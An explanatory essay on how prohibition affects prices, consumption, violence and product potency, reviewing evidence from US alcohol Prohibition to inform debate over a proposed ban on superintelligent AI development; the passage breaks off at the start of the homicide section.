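# Prices and black markets under alcohol and drug prohibition, and what they imply for a ban on AI development

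## How a ban changes prices, spending and products

Prohibition makes it a crime to produce or sell a good. Governments have tried it on alcohol, cocaine and heroin, and a campaign now wants it for one branch of artificial intelligence (AI). Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that in October 2025 a group including the prince and the AI pioneer Hinton called for a ban on superintelligence, meaning an AI system that greatly outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on its development until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Senator Sanders announced a bill for a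 permanent ban. Some opponents reply that other countries would continue development. ITIF (2026), a technology-policy think tank in Washington, objected that the bill would give China a strategic advantage. Others reply that bans create black markets, and one critic in Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) predicted black-market versions of the technology. The history of alcohol and drugs supports this second reply, because bans raised prices and usually cut consumption but also created criminal trades, some of which sold more dangerous products. Whether an AI ban would have similar effects depends on what caused them, and on whether the same causes are present in AI development, which now needs large, costly and visible equipment.

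### Demand, supply and elasticity

A black market is trade in a good whose production or sale is illegal. It has buyers, sellers and prices like any other market, but no courts, labels or inspection. *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices* (Caulkins and Reuter, 2010) sets out the standard economic analysis for drugs. The demand curve gives the quantity that buyers want at each price, the supply curve gives the quantity that sellers offer at each price, and the market settles where the curves cross. Arresting dealers shifts the supply curve, because dealers who face prison want more money for the same quantity and so offer less at any given price. The price rises, and some buyers buy less or stop buying.

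The price elasticity of demand is the percentage change in the quantity people buy when the price rises by one percent. At an elasticity of −0.5, a one percent price rise cuts purchases by half a percent. Demand is inelastic when that cut is smaller than one percent. Total spending then rises with the price, because the price rises by a larger proportion than the quantity falls.

Caulkins and Reuter call this elasticity perhaps the most important number for judging whether restricting supply reduces drug harm. Overdoses and dependence rise with the quantity people consume, while corruption, thefts by users who need money and fights between dealers rise with the amount people spend. A ban on a good with inelastic demand can therefore both reduce overdoses and increase theft.

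The elasticity is hard to measure because nobody keeps sales records for an illegal good. Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006), in *The Market for Illegal Goods*, wrote that no reliable estimates existed, though the ones they had were generally below one in size and clustered around one-half. Gallet (2014), in *Can Price Get the Monkey Off Our Back?*, pooled 462 estimates and found that demand responded less to price for marijuana than for cocaine or heroin. His results also depended on whether a study modelled the short run or the long run. The theory of addiction that Becker and colleagues favour implies a larger response over the long run, as habits adjust. A later review by Payne, Manning and colleagues (2020), *The price elasticity of demand for illicit drugs*, found demand to be on average "weakly" inelastic, which suggests a figure below one but not far below. Higher prices therefore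 do reduce the quantity demanded, and most researchers find demand inelastic, but how inelastic it is remains much less clear.

### Why buyers pay for the seller's risk

*Risks and Prices* (Peter Reuter and Mark Kleiman, 1986) gives the standard explanation of why dealers who risk prison can charge more. Miners and deep-sea divers earn more than people who do comparable but safer work, because otherwise they would switch to it. Drug dealers likewise want extra pay, called risk compensation, for the chance of arrest, prison, injury or death. If the price of drugs doesn't provide it, enough of them leave the trade to push the price up until it does.

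Seizures raise prices more directly. Caulkins and Reuter consider a case in which police seize one third of all drugs every year. Traffickers respond by shipping 1.5 kilograms for every kilogram that users consume, and users pay for the lost half-kilogram too. Enforcement therefore acts almost like a tax, but the government collects no revenue from it. The same researchers estimate that in 1990, compensation for prison and physical danger made up more than half the cost of cocaine.

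There is some direct evidence that criminals earn a premium for risk. *The Risks and Rewards of Criminal Activity* (Viscusi 1986) used a sample of black inner-city youths who reported their crimes, their income from crime and their own estimates of the dangers. On average, premiums for the risks of arrest, conviction and prison made up between one-half and two-thirds of all crime income. This is good support for the mechanism, but the data are self-reported and cover crime in general, so they can't be used to estimate what a heroin wholesaler charges.

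In *Limited Rationality and the Limits of Supply Reduction*, Caulkins and MacCoun (2003) explored the possibility that dealers do not respond to risk as simple models of rational choice assume. Retail prices of cocaine and heroin had fallen by 70 to 80% while enforcement grew tougher, the reverse of what risk compensation implies. Caulkins and Reuter (2010) kept the 1986 theory as an account of long-run averages but conceded that markets can behave quite differently in the short run.

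### The Becker, Murphy and Grossman model

Becker and colleagues turned this reasoning into a formula. Let c be the cost of a unit in a legal market. An illegal seller also spends A per unit on avoiding detection. They define A broadly, so that it takes in every other handicap of working outside the law, such as slower transport, clumsier production and contracts that no court will enforce. Police catch each unit with probability p. When they do, the seller loses the unit and suffers a penalty worth F in money. Instead of the probability, the formula uses the odds of capture, θ = p/(1 − p). Competition among sellers then pushes the price down to the expected cost of one delivered unit:

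price = (c + A)(1 + θ) + θF

The factor 1 + θ is the number of units a seller must send for one to arrive. If police seize one third of them, p is 1/3 and θ is 0.5, which gives the 1.5 kilograms in the earlier example. The last term is the cost of punishment, because θ units are seized for every unit that arrives.

Suppose that a unit costs $10 to make and $20 to conceal, that police catch one unit in five, and that the penalty is equivalent to losing $100. The odds of being caught are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, so the good sells for ($10 + $20) × 1.25 + 0.25 × $100 = $62.50 instead of $10. Of the $52.50 that the ban adds, $20 covers concealment, $7.50 covers lost goods and $25 compensates sellers for punishment.

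At this price, sellers break even on average. A seller whose unit gets through spends $30 and receives $62.50, for a gain of $32.50. A seller whom the police catch loses the $30 and suffers the $100 penalty, for a loss of $130. Four units get through for every one captured, so the gains total $130 and offset the loss. But the sellers who escape make large profits, which Becker and colleagues see as the source of the money that corrupts officials.

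The elasticity is used to convert the change in price into a change in consumption. Because this price change is so large, the effect of each one-percent increase has to be compounded. If the elasticity is constant, consumption is multiplied by 6.25 (the ratio of the new price to the old) raised to the power of the elasticity.

| Elasticity of demand | Consumption, as a share of the legal level | Spending, as a multiple of the legal level |
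| --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 | 40% | 2.5 |
| −0.9 | 19% | 1.2 |
| −1.0 | 16% | 1.0 |
| −1.5 | 6.4% | 0.4 |

At an elasticity of −0.5, the typical estimate in the 2006 article, consumption falls to 40% of its old level and spending rises to 2.5 times its old level. At −0.9, which is also consistent with the published estimates, spending rises by only a fifth. At −1.5, consumption falls to 6.4% and spending to 40%. The table assumes that the elasticity stays constant while the price rises sixfold, which can't be established from estimates based on smaller price changes.

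Competing sellers only cover their costs on average, so buyers' total spending equals the trade's total costs. Suppose buyers took 100 units in the legal market for $1,000, all of which went on production. Under the ban, with an elasticity of −0.5, they buy 40 units for $2,500. Sellers must send out 50 units to deliver those 40. The 50 units cost $500 to make and $1,000 to conceal, and the remaining $1,000 compensates sellers for ten captures at $100 each. Production has halved, while concealment and punishment have gone from nothing to four times the cost of production. In this sense, inelastic demand draws resources into crime. With an elasticity of −1.5, buyers would take only 6.4 units for $400, so total spending would fall along with the quantity sold.

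Harsher penalties increase these effects. If the penalty doubles to $200, the price rises by at most $25, to $87.50 (less if sellers find it cheaper to hide better). With the full increase and an elasticity of −0.5, consumption falls from 40% to 34% of the legal level, and spending rises from 2.5 to almost 3 times the legal level.

All this assumes that sellers can expand or shrink the trade at a constant cost per unit. If supply is also inelastic, the same burden on sellers raises the price less and reduces sales less, so Becker and colleagues find enforcement even harder to justify.

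### When a ban pays, and when a tax does better

Becker and colleagues then ask when this expense is worth it. They compare the private value of a unit, which is what its buyer will pay, with its social value, which is the private value minus the harm to other people. They conclude that if demand is inelastic and the last unit has any positive social value, the best level of enforcement is zero, even if police work costs the government nothing. Cutting consumption removes something of value and raises the total cost of supplying what is left.

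They make an exception for goods with negative social value, meaning that the harm to others exceeds the value to users. Enforcement can then be worthwhile, but if demand is inelastic, the harm must be large. At an elasticity of −0.5, it must be more than twice the value to users, so a good that sells for $10 must do more than $20 of harm per unit to justify any enforcement. The threshold also rises with the price. Once enforcement has driven the price to $62.50, a further increase is justified only if the harm exceeds $125 per unit. At an elasticity of −1.5, harm above two-thirds of the price can be enough. These thresholds exclude government spending on police and prisons, which would raise them.

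They would rather tax many goods that do harm but fall short of this standard. Suppose the government in the worked example legalises the good, taxes it at just under $52.50 a unit and enforces the law against untaxed sales as strictly as it enforced the ban. Legal firms can then charge slightly less than $62.50. Smugglers can't match that price because their costs have not changed, so police have almost none left to catch. Buyers still take about 40 units and spend about $2,500, but now $400 covers production and roughly $2,100 goes to the treasury. The government could cut consumption by more than a sensible ban would if it set the tax higher and raised the expected punishment for smugglers to match.

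This result assumes that the government can punish underground sellers as severely as it needs to, and that illegality does not in itself deter many people. Critics of legalisation would not readily accept these assumptions, and Becker and colleagues concede that the evidence on the second is unclear. They also credit Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer (2001) with a practical argument for bans. When a good is illegal, finding it is evidence of a crime, whereas it can be difficult to prove that somebody failed to pay tax on a legal good. A tax also lets anyone willing to pay it keep buying, so it suits a good of which the government can tolerate some consumption. If every unit of a good does more harm than it is worth, the best legal quantity in the model is zero, at least before enforcement costs are counted.

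### Obedient buyers, tougher police and larger markets

The worked example assumes that the whole burden of the ban falls on sellers and that every former buyer stays in the market. Prieger and Kulick (2014), in *Violence in Illicit Markets*, drop both assumptions. Some people will not buy an illegal good at any price. If 60% of buyers in the worked example obey the law and the elasticity is −0.5, consumption falls to 16% of the legal level, and buyers spend as much on the criminal trade as they spent on the legal trade before the ban. Prieger and Kulick's study of a possible ban on menthol cigarettes received funding under a contract to Altria, a tobacco company; they state that the funder exercised no editorial control.

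Punishing buyers has a similar effect. If buyers treat the risk of arrest as equivalent to a 50% increase in the street price, spending in the example is about 2 times the legal level instead of 2.5. Prieger and Kulick add that compliance may spread, because people are more willing to break a law when others break it, and each offender is less likely to be arrested when there are more of them. They also show that in a market with a few large sellers, tougher enforcement can lower revenue even when revenue would rise in the competitive model.

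For menthol cigarettes, they still expected enforcement to increase violence under the most plausible assumptions, unless legal electronic cigarettes met enough of the demand. A tobacco company has an interest in that conclusion, but the conditions that weaken it come from the same study. Whether criminals end up with more money therefore depends on how many buyers comply and whether they have something legal to buy instead, as well as on how inelastic demand is.

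Toughening a ban may raise prices much less than having one does. Pollack and Reuter (2014), in *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?*, accept that prohibition keeps drug prices far above legal levels, but they found little evidence that stricter enforcement raises them further. The studies are few and have serious measurement problems, so this lack of evidence doesn't prove that stricter enforcement has no effect. Caulkins and Reuter similarly argue that illegality with modest enforcement produces most of the price increase, and that more arrests in an established market add little.

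The formula can account for part of this. Much of A arises as soon as the trade becomes illegal, because sellers can no longer use courts, large premises or machinery. Drug dealers dilute and package by hand because police can too easily find fixed equipment, though simple machines do the same job for sugar at a small fraction of the cost. Lengthening an already long prison sentence does not make this work any slower.

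Prices also depend on the size of the market. Suppose the police in the example can catch ten units a year, however many sellers send out. When sellers send out 50 units, the police catch one in five, and the price is $62.50. When sellers send out 500, the police catch one in fifty, and the price drops to about $33 even if sellers hide their goods as carefully as before. The same police force can thus keep prices high in a small market but not in a large one. Caulkins and Reuter argue on similar grounds that enforcement is better at preventing a mass market than at shrinking one. They give some examples of prevention but none of enforcement shrinking a mass market. They also admit that the claim about prevention is hard to test, because a market that never grew leaves little to study.

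### Why illegal sellers turn to violence

Unlike a shopkeeper, a drug dealer cannot call the police about a robbery or sue over an unpaid debt or a bad delivery. He holds cash and valuable goods, and everyone around him knows he cannot report their theft. In a 1991 passage that Prieger and Kulick quote, Reuter also pointed to the workforce, mostly young men with little education, and concluded that violence was likely to be an important way of settling the trade's many disputes.

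Illegal sellers can also compete by driving rivals off a street corner, whereas a legal firm has to win customers by offering them something better. The reward for taking a corner grows with its revenue, so economists generally expect violence to depend on the revenue in a market rather than the quantity sold. In the worked example, the same ban multiplies revenue by 2.5 at an elasticity of −0.5 and cuts it to 40% of its original level at −1.5.

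Police pressure can add to violence in ways that don't depend on dealers' revenue. When police arrest an established dealer, others fight over his territory. Longer sentences give dealers more reason to frighten witnesses. Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel argued in 1995 that someone already hiding from the police over drugs needs little extra effort to hide from them over an assault. Prieger and Kulick cite two reviews of the research, one of which they wrote with a colleague, in which nearly all the studies linked stricter drug enforcement to more violence. Some of that association may arise because police tend to concentrate on places where violence is already rising.

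A ban also changes who sells the product. Becker and colleagues note that during alcohol Prohibition in the United States, most legal producers left the industry and were replaced by firms more skilled at evading or bribing the police. Legal firms survive by making a product cheaply, whereas these firms had to stay out of prison and enforce agreements without courts, both of which are easier for firms willing to use threats.

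The way a ban is enforced can affect how much violence accompanies it. Caulkins and Reuter recommend a modest general level of enforcement, with special attention to dealers who attack competitors or employ children. Dealers would then face an added penalty for violence, whereas across-the-board arrests penalize them only for selling.

### Why bans favour stronger products

A ban can change the product as well as its price. The iron law of prohibition is the claim that stricter enforcement moves an illegal market towards stronger, more compact products. The argument isn't certain enough to justify calling it an iron law, but the mechanism, which works through relative prices, is sound.

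Alcohol is the clearest example. A litre of beer at 5% contains 50 millilitres of pure alcohol, and a litre of spirits at 40% contains 400. If a litre of either costs the same to hide, hiding the beer costs eight times as much per millilitre of alcohol. Suppose that beer legally costs $5 a litre and spirits cost $40, so that 10 millilitres of alcohol cost $1 in both. If concealment adds $20 a litre, beer rises to $25 and spirits to $60, and 10 millilitres of alcohol then cost $5 as beer but $1.50 as spirits. People who drink mainly for the alcohol now have a reason to switch to spirits. Sellers do too, because one van of spirits carries as much alcohol as eight vans of beer.

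The pull towards stronger products depends on costs that rise with bulk. Other costs of a ban do not change relative prices. If police seize the same share of every shipment, or courts set fines by the quantity of pure alcohol, the prices of beer and spirits rise in the same proportion. The pull should therefore be greatest where smugglers need to save space, and weaker where the law grades penalties by potency or where customers care about taste as much as intoxication. It does not by itself determine total consumption, which can fall while the average drink gets stronger.

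Near the final buyer, dealers also have a reason to do the opposite and dilute the drug. Because nobody labels or inspects the powder, a dealer can add filler without the customer knowing at the time of sale. Economists who study drugs therefore use the purity-adjusted price, the price per unit of pure drug, which counts dilution as a price rise. In Caulkins and Reuter's example, a gram of powder that is half cocaine and sells for $100 has a purity-adjusted price of $200. A drug can cross a border in concentrated form and reach the street much weaker, with a different dilution in each batch. This variation may be more dangerous for users than the average strength. Someone used to 20% purity who unknowingly takes their usual amount from a 60% batch gets three times the intended dose.

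## US alcohol Prohibition: prices and drinking

The United States banned the alcohol trade from January 1920 to December 1933. Nobody kept sales records for illegal liquor, so economists have estimated Americans' drinking from deaths, arrests and hospital admissions. Most find that drinking fell steeply at first and then partly recovered. They disagree about how much lower it was by the late 1920s than it would have been without the ban.

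### What the law banned

The Eighteenth Amendment banned making, selling, transporting, importing or exporting intoxicating liquor for drinking. The National Prohibition Act, usually called the Volstead Act, counted any drink with at least 0.5% alcohol as intoxicating, so the ban covered beer and wine as well as spirits. But neither law made it a crime to buy or drink liquor, according to the National Commission on Law Observance and Enforcement's *Report on the Enforcement of the Prohibition Laws of the United States* (1931). People could keep lawfully acquired liquor at home for themselves, their families and their guests. A first-time seller risked a fine of up to $1,000 or six months in prison until 1929, when Congress raised the maximum to $10,000 and five years.

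Beer with 3.2% alcohol became legal in most of the country in April 1933, and the Twenty-first Amendment repealed national Prohibition on December 5 (Levine and Reinarman 1991, *From Prohibition to Regulation*).

Many Americans had lived under some kind of ban before 1920. Dills and Miron (2003), in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, count thirty-two states that had adopted one, most of them rural and thinly populated. Many of these laws were weak. Alabama let each citizen import two quarts of spirits every fifteen days. Georgia banned making and selling alcohol in 1908 but at first allowed unlimited imports for personal use, according to a survey by the anti-Prohibition Moderation League, reproduced in America in Class (2012). During the First World War the federal government added its own restrictions. It stopped distillers from turning foodstuffs into spirits in 1917, closed the breweries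 in 1918 and banned all sales of liquor for drinking from July 1919. These earlier bans and restrictions make it hard to find a normal year to compare with Prohibition.

Federal enforcement cost $7.0 million in the fiscal year 1921 and $14.9 million in 1930, according to the National Commission on Law Observance and Enforcement. Narcotics took about a tenth of the budget, which leaves roughly $6.3 million and $13.5 million for alcohol. These figures exclude Coast Guard spending, which averaged over $13 million a year according to Thornton (1991), an economist writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The Prohibition service had about 1,500 enforcement staff for the whole country in 1920 and 2,800 in 1930. By 1930 it had dismissed 1,604 employees for offences that included bribery, extortion and theft. In the formula of Becker and colleagues, the chance of capture was probably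 low, and the penalty was also low until 1929.

### How far prices rose

The main price evidence comes from the economist Clark Warburton, who collected prices for 1911–1915 and 1926–1930 in *The Economic Results of Prohibition* (1932). By his figures, alcohol roughly tripled in price between the two periods. The price of beer, the bulkier drink, rose more than that of spirits. Thornton found the same difference in price quotations that the economist Irving Fisher gathered at the time.

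Dills and Miron point out that Warburton did not adjust for inflation. General prices rose by about 75% between his two periods, so a tripling in dollars means that alcohol became only about 1.7 times as expensive relative to other goods. Warburton also recorded a very wide range of prices. The lowest were below pre-Prohibition prices even before adjusting for inflation, and a buyer who found a cheap supply had good reason to stock up. Nobody knows how much people bought at each price, so the average price they paid can't be calculated. Thornton's own estimate, which Dills and Miron also cite, is a rise of about 500%, to six times the old price.

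The lower estimates are worth taking seriously because legal brewers and distillers had paid heavy taxes, which bootleggers mostly avoided. For many years the liquor trade had supplied over a quarter of federal revenue. Miron (1999), in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, suggested that illegal suppliers could avoid taxes and regulations at little cost, which would have offset part of the cost of hiding from the police. The formula in the previous section leaves this out because it starts from the cost of a good in an untaxed legal market. A ban on a heavily taxed good may therefore raise its price much less than the formula predicts.

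### How Miron and Zwiebel estimated drinking

The best-known estimate of drinking during Prohibition relies on proxies, which are recorded series that rise and fall with consumption. In *Alcohol Consumption during Prohibition*, Miron and Zwiebel (1991) used four: deaths from cirrhosis of the liver, deaths from alcoholism, admissions to mental hospitals for alcoholic psychosis, and arrests for drunkenness. They estimated how each proxy moved with consumption in years when alcohol was legal and both were recorded, then used those relationships to infer consumption from the proxies during Prohibition.

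They concluded that consumption fell to about 30% of its pre-Prohibition level at the start of Prohibition, then rose to 60–70% over the next several years.

A single proxy for drinking would not have been enough, because deaths from alcoholism rebounded during the 1920s while deaths from cirrhosis stayed low. Deaths from alcoholism averaged 5.2 per 100,000 people a year from 1910 to 1916, according to a table reproduced by the Schaffer Online Library of Drug Policy. The rate fell to 1.0 in 1920, about a fifth of its earlier level, and then rose to an average of 3.9 for 1926–1929, about three-quarters of that level. American Heritage gives a cirrhosis death rate of 14.8 per 100,000 in 1907 and 7.1 in 1920, and says that it stayed at or below 7.5 throughout the 1920s.

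Cirrhosis usually follows years of heavy drinking, but the liver can partly heal when a drinker stops. Cirrhosis deaths may therefore drop soon after people cut down and take much longer to rise when they start again, which would hide a rebound in drinking. Alcoholism deaths may exaggerate a rebound because they include some deaths from poisoned liquor. Arrests depend on how strictly the police treat drunks, and hospital admissions depend partly on how many beds there are. Since these errors have different causes, agreement between several proxies is stronger evidence than any one of them.

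Warburton had reached a similar result from death rates, arrests and production. He estimated that between 1911–1914 and 1927–1930, beer drinking per person fell by about 70%, while wine drinking rose by 65% and spirits drinking by 10%. Levine and Reinarman used his estimates in a table of alcohol consumption, which shows a fall from 2.4 gallons of pure alcohol per person aged 15 or over in 1915 to 1.5 gallons in 1930, or 63% of the 1915 level. This agrees well with Miron and Zwiebel's results but does not independently confirm them, because Warburton relied partly on the same kinds of evidence.

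Fisher, who supported the ban, thought it had worked far better, cutting drinking to 10 or 15% of its old level (*The Stock Market Crash*, Fisher, 1930). By the late 1920s, deaths from cirrhosis and alcoholism were both far above that share of their old levels.

### What the figures imply about demand

Suppose that the price tripled and consumption fell to 65% of its old level, the middle of Miron and Zwiebel's range. With a constant elasticity, 3 raised to the power of the elasticity must equal 0.65. This gives

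elasticity = ln(0.65) ÷ ln(3) ≈ −0.4

which is close to the −0.5 that Becker and colleagues treat as typical of illegal goods. Spending would be 3 × 0.65 = 1.95 times its old level. Drinkers would have bought a third less alcohol and paid almost twice as much for it. If Fisher had been right about consumption, spending would instead have dropped to between 30 and 45% of its old level.

But this calculation uses prices in dollars, and buyers respond to what alcohol costs relative to everything else. Adjusting for the 75% inflation changes the answer a good deal:

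| Estimate of the price rise | Price relative to other goods | Implied elasticity | Spending after inflation, as a multiple of the old level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three times in dollars (Warburton) | 1.7 times | −0.8 | 1.1 |
| Six times in dollars (Thornton) | 3.4 times | −0.35 | 2.2 |

Demand is inelastic in both rows, but in the first it is close to the point where spending stops rising with price. The Cato Institute's paper states that Americans spent more on alcohol each year during Prohibition than before it. Both rows are consistent with that, and by the table's figures, spending could have risen by as little as a tenth or more than doubled. The −0.4 is based on the unadjusted price and should not be used as an estimate of how drinkers respond to price.

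The calculation also treats alcohol as one good with one price, although beer and spirits moved in opposite directions and some drinkers switched between them. It assumes that the higher price caused the whole fall in drinking, so that nobody gave up alcohol out of respect for the law or because they could not find any. It also assumes that without the ban Americans would have drunk as much in the late 1920s as they had before the war.

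### Which years to compare with

That last assumption is the most doubtful. Miron and Zwiebel found that drinking right after repeal was almost the same as in the last years of Prohibition, and that it took roughly another decade to return to its pre-Prohibition level. Levine and Reinarman's figures show the same pattern, with consumption at 1.5 gallons per person in both 1930 and 1935 and 1.6 in 1940. Drinking in 1930 was 38% below its 1915 level but only 6% below its level in 1940, when alcohol had been legal for more than six years.

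Neither 1915 nor the 1930s is a clean benchmark for drinking under Prohibition. Between 1915 and the 1920s, the United States went through a war and a collapse in immigration. If drinking would have fallen in those years anyway, a comparison with 1915 overstates the ban's effect. In the 1930s, the Depression left people with less to spend on drink, and many adults had formed their habits while alcohol was illegal. A comparison with that decade understates Prohibition's effect if those habits kept drinking low after repeal.

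Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka (2021), in *Legalise it*, choose years that make the effect look even larger. They report that consumption per person fell by 63% between 1910 and 1934, the first full year after repeal, and treat this as an effect of Prohibition. But their series counts recorded sales, and they acknowledge that people could still get illegal alcohol after 1934, so the 1934 figure probably leaves out some bootleg alcohol.

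Warburton found that, except in the first three years of Prohibition, people drank more under the ban than in 1917–1919, when the government relied on high taxes and limits on production and sale. Other countries also cut drinking without a ban. Levine and Reinarman report that cirrhosis deaths in Australia fell from 9.15 per 100,000 in 1912 to 3.83 in 1933 under controls that left alcohol legal. This 58% fall is slightly larger than the American one between 1907 and 1920. They conclude that US regulation after repeal held drinking down almost as well as Prohibition had. That seems too strong for the 1930s, because the Depression also held drinking down.

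### How much of the fall Prohibition caused

Later researchers tried to separate the effect of the ban from other influences on drinking. Miron did this with national data in a 1999 article and concluded that Prohibition had a modest effect on drinking and may have increased it. This could be because prices hardly rose, but he also suggested that demand might be quite inelastic, or that the ban made alcohol more attractive because it was forbidden.

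Dills and Miron then examined cirrhosis deaths by state. The national rate averaged 7.3 per 100,000 during Prohibition and 11.5 in the other years between 1900 and 1997. But it had started to fall in 1908 and began to fall faster around 1916. By 1919 it was almost as low as in 1920, when national Prohibition began and the decline stopped. State bans don't explain the earlier decline, because the steepest falls came in states without bans, including New York, Pennsylvania and New Jersey.

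Their statistical model relates a state's cirrhosis death rate to its rate in the previous year, state and national prohibition, alcohol taxes, income, age and sex. It also includes a separate term for 1917–1919 and the British cirrhosis rate, which they use to allow for changes in attitudes to drink, since the temperance movement was active in both countries. They find that about half of any change in the cirrhosis rate remains five years later, so the low rate of 1919 would have kept deaths down through much of the 1920s even without the Eighteenth Amendment.

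Dills and Miron used the model to simulate the years from 1920 without Prohibition and compared the result with actual deaths. They conclude that Prohibition reduced cirrhosis by 10–20%. The average across their versions of the model is a 12.6% reduction, but individual versions range from a 31% reduction to a 21% increase, so the estimate is less certain than the 10–20% range suggests. It also excludes any effect of the wartime restrictions. Dills and Miron doubt that those restrictions mattered much, partly because Congress provided no money to enforce them and partly because the influenza epidemic of 1918 probably killed many people who would otherwise have died of cirrhosis, but they can't rule out an effect. If the closing of the distilleries and breweries counts as an early stage of Prohibition, the policy may have reduced cirrhosis by more than 10–20%.

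They were surprised that the effect was so small because, with a price rise of 500% and a mid-range elasticity, they expected cirrhosis to fall to almost nothing. They seem to have reached this by multiplying the percentage price rise by the elasticity. If the effect is compounded instead, a sixfold price and an elasticity of −0.5 reduce drinking to 41% of its old level. Deaths then fall by 30–47%, using their own estimates of how cirrhosis responds to drinking. This is still a larger fall than they found, but the gap is much smaller. They suggest that heavy drinkers, who account for most cirrhosis, may hardly respond to price, or that prices rose less than Thornton thought. Both explanations seem plausible, and if the first is right, cirrhosis also understates how much moderate drinkers cut back.

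Drunkenness arrests reflect changes in drinking much sooner than liver disease does. Dills, Jacobson and Miron (2005) used surveys of city police departments by two campaign groups, one for Prohibition and one against it. The larger survey covered up to 599 cities. Before 1920, arrests in both surveys had followed alcohol consumption closely, with correlations of 0.89 and 0.95. After adjusting for state bans, taxes, income and the share of young people in the population, they found that Prohibition cut arrests by roughly 20–30% in 1920–1922 and had almost no effect on them in 1923–1925.

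The second result is weaker than it looks. For the larger survey, the estimate of "about nothing" has a margin of error from a quarter fewer arrests to a quarter more. Unadjusted arrests from 1923 on were still 36–52% below their average before 1918, and in the model, other causes account for that whole gap. One of them is the share of the population aged 15 to 24. In the full-sample estimates, one extra percentage point in that share goes with 42–56% more arrests. That seems too large an effect to come from young people alone, so the variable probably picks up other national changes of those years, possibly including some of the effect of Prohibition itself.

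The economist Philip Cook judges Prohibition more favourably. According to a Federalist opinion piece against marijuana legalisation (2019), his book *Paying the Tab* (2007) argues that Prohibition clearly reduced drinking and cites the sharp fall in deaths from cirrhosis and alcoholism. He told Vox, in an interview quoted in The Glittering Eye's *It Worked*, that the policy was successful "to some extent" on its own terms. Cook wants higher alcohol taxes and other limits on supply, and objects when people cite Prohibition as proof that such measures can't work.

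The evidence supports him for the early 1920s, when even the sceptical arrest study finds a substantial drop. For the later years, his case depends on how much of the fall in cirrhosis before 1920 was due to bans, which the data don't settle. Taken together, this work seems to support a lasting reduction of between a tenth and a third, compared with what Americans would otherwise have drunk. The upper end assumes that 1915 is a good guide to the 1920s, which it probably isn't.

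### Repeal and infant deaths

The end of Prohibition gives researchers a better comparison than its start. The country went dry all at once, but after 1933 states and counties could decide whether to allow alcohol sales. Researchers can therefore treat repeal as a natural experiment, comparing places that allowed sales with places that did not.

*Infant Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition* (Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka, 2021), by the same economists as *Legalise it*, treats every county as fully dry before 1934. It then sorts counties into three groups: those that allowed sales, those that banned sales but bordered a county that allowed them, and those that banned sales and had only dry neighbours. The last group is the comparison group. Relative to that group, infant mortality from 1933 to 1939 rose by 4.0% in counties that allowed sales and by 4.7% in the dry counties next to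 them. If the estimates are right, repeal led to 26,960 infant deaths over six years, or about 4,500 a year.

All the counties went through the Depression and the medical advances of the 1930s, so national trends can't explain these differences. Local trends might, because counties chose whether to allow alcohol, and those that did so may have differed in ways that also affected infants. The similar rise in neighbouring dry counties could have occurred because residents drove across the county line to buy alcohol, or because some regional change affected both. An earlier draft, quoted in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, put the increase in those dry counties at roughly 3%, so the estimated size depends somewhat on data and method.

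Jacks and colleagues have some evidence that the cause was heavier drinking during pregnancy by women with a drinking problem, though they say other explanations are possible. A follow-up by Jacks, Pendakur and two colleagues, *Later-Life Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition*, lends this some support. It found that people born in the 1930s in states that allowed alcohol had a 3.3% higher death rate between 1990 and 2004 than those born in dry states. *Urban Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition*, by the original three, also links repeal to a benefit, fewer accidental deaths in cities.

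None of these studies measures drinking. But if the explanation is right, Prohibition was still preventing some harmful drinking in its final year, even though total consumption barely changed when it ended. Both can be true because the Depression could have reduced drinking in general while legal sales increased it among some mothers.

### Price, access and respect for the law

Miron and Zwiebel concluded that Prohibition reduced drinking mainly by raising the price, and that social pressure and respect for the law contributed little. Much of the evidence fits this. The law did not forbid drinking, so a customer could feel that only the seller was breaking it. Beer rose most in price and lost most of its market, whereas people drank slightly more spirits than before. If millions had been abstaining only because the trade was illegal, one would expect drinking to have surged at repeal, but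 it did not.

Differences in drinking by income also suggest that price was the main restraint. Fisher observed that the poor, who had been the saloons' main customers, could no longer afford whiskey at $2.50 a pint. The National Commission on Law Observance and Enforcement reported in 1931 that wealthy, business and professional families were drinking in large numbers, openly disregarding the law. If respect for the law had been the main restraint, it is not obvious why it would have restrained the poor so much more than these families.

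Still, the price data are too weak to show that respect for the law had no effect. Warburton's price after inflation is 1.7 times the old level. With an elasticity of −0.5, that increase alone would reduce consumption to 76% of its old level. Drinking would have to fall by another 15% to reach 65%, and obedience to the law is one possible reason. With Thornton's price, the same elasticity gives 54%, so the price increase alone would more than account for the fall to 65%.

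Access probably mattered most at the start. Drinking was lowest in 1920, when federal enforcement had its smallest budget and newest staff, and it recovered while enforcement spending grew. The ban had closed the legal breweries, distilleries and saloons at once, and bootleggers needed time to replace them. Some people may also have obeyed the law at first and stopped when they saw their neighbours ignoring it, which is how Prieger and Kulick would expect compliance to break down. By the later 1920s, alcohol was easy to find in most of the country. Jacks and colleagues, citing Cook, conclude that Prohibition had changed the price of alcohol more than its availability.

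## US alcohol Prohibition: homicide and poisoned liquor

The gang murders and poisonous liquor that Prohibition is remembered for were real. It is much less clear whether the ban increased the total number of murders, because people who drink less also commit fewer drunken killings. People were poisoned mainly because nobody inspected illegal liquor and because a federal rule required manufacturers to make industrial alcohol undrinkable, which they usually did by adding poison.

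### The national murder rate

People who argue that Prohibition raised the murder rate usually start with a graph. Thornton's paper for the Cato Institute plots the national homicide rate, which rose from 6 per 100,000 people before Prohibition to nearly 10 in 1933 and fell after repeal. Thornton calls the relationship between Prohibition and homicide undeniable.

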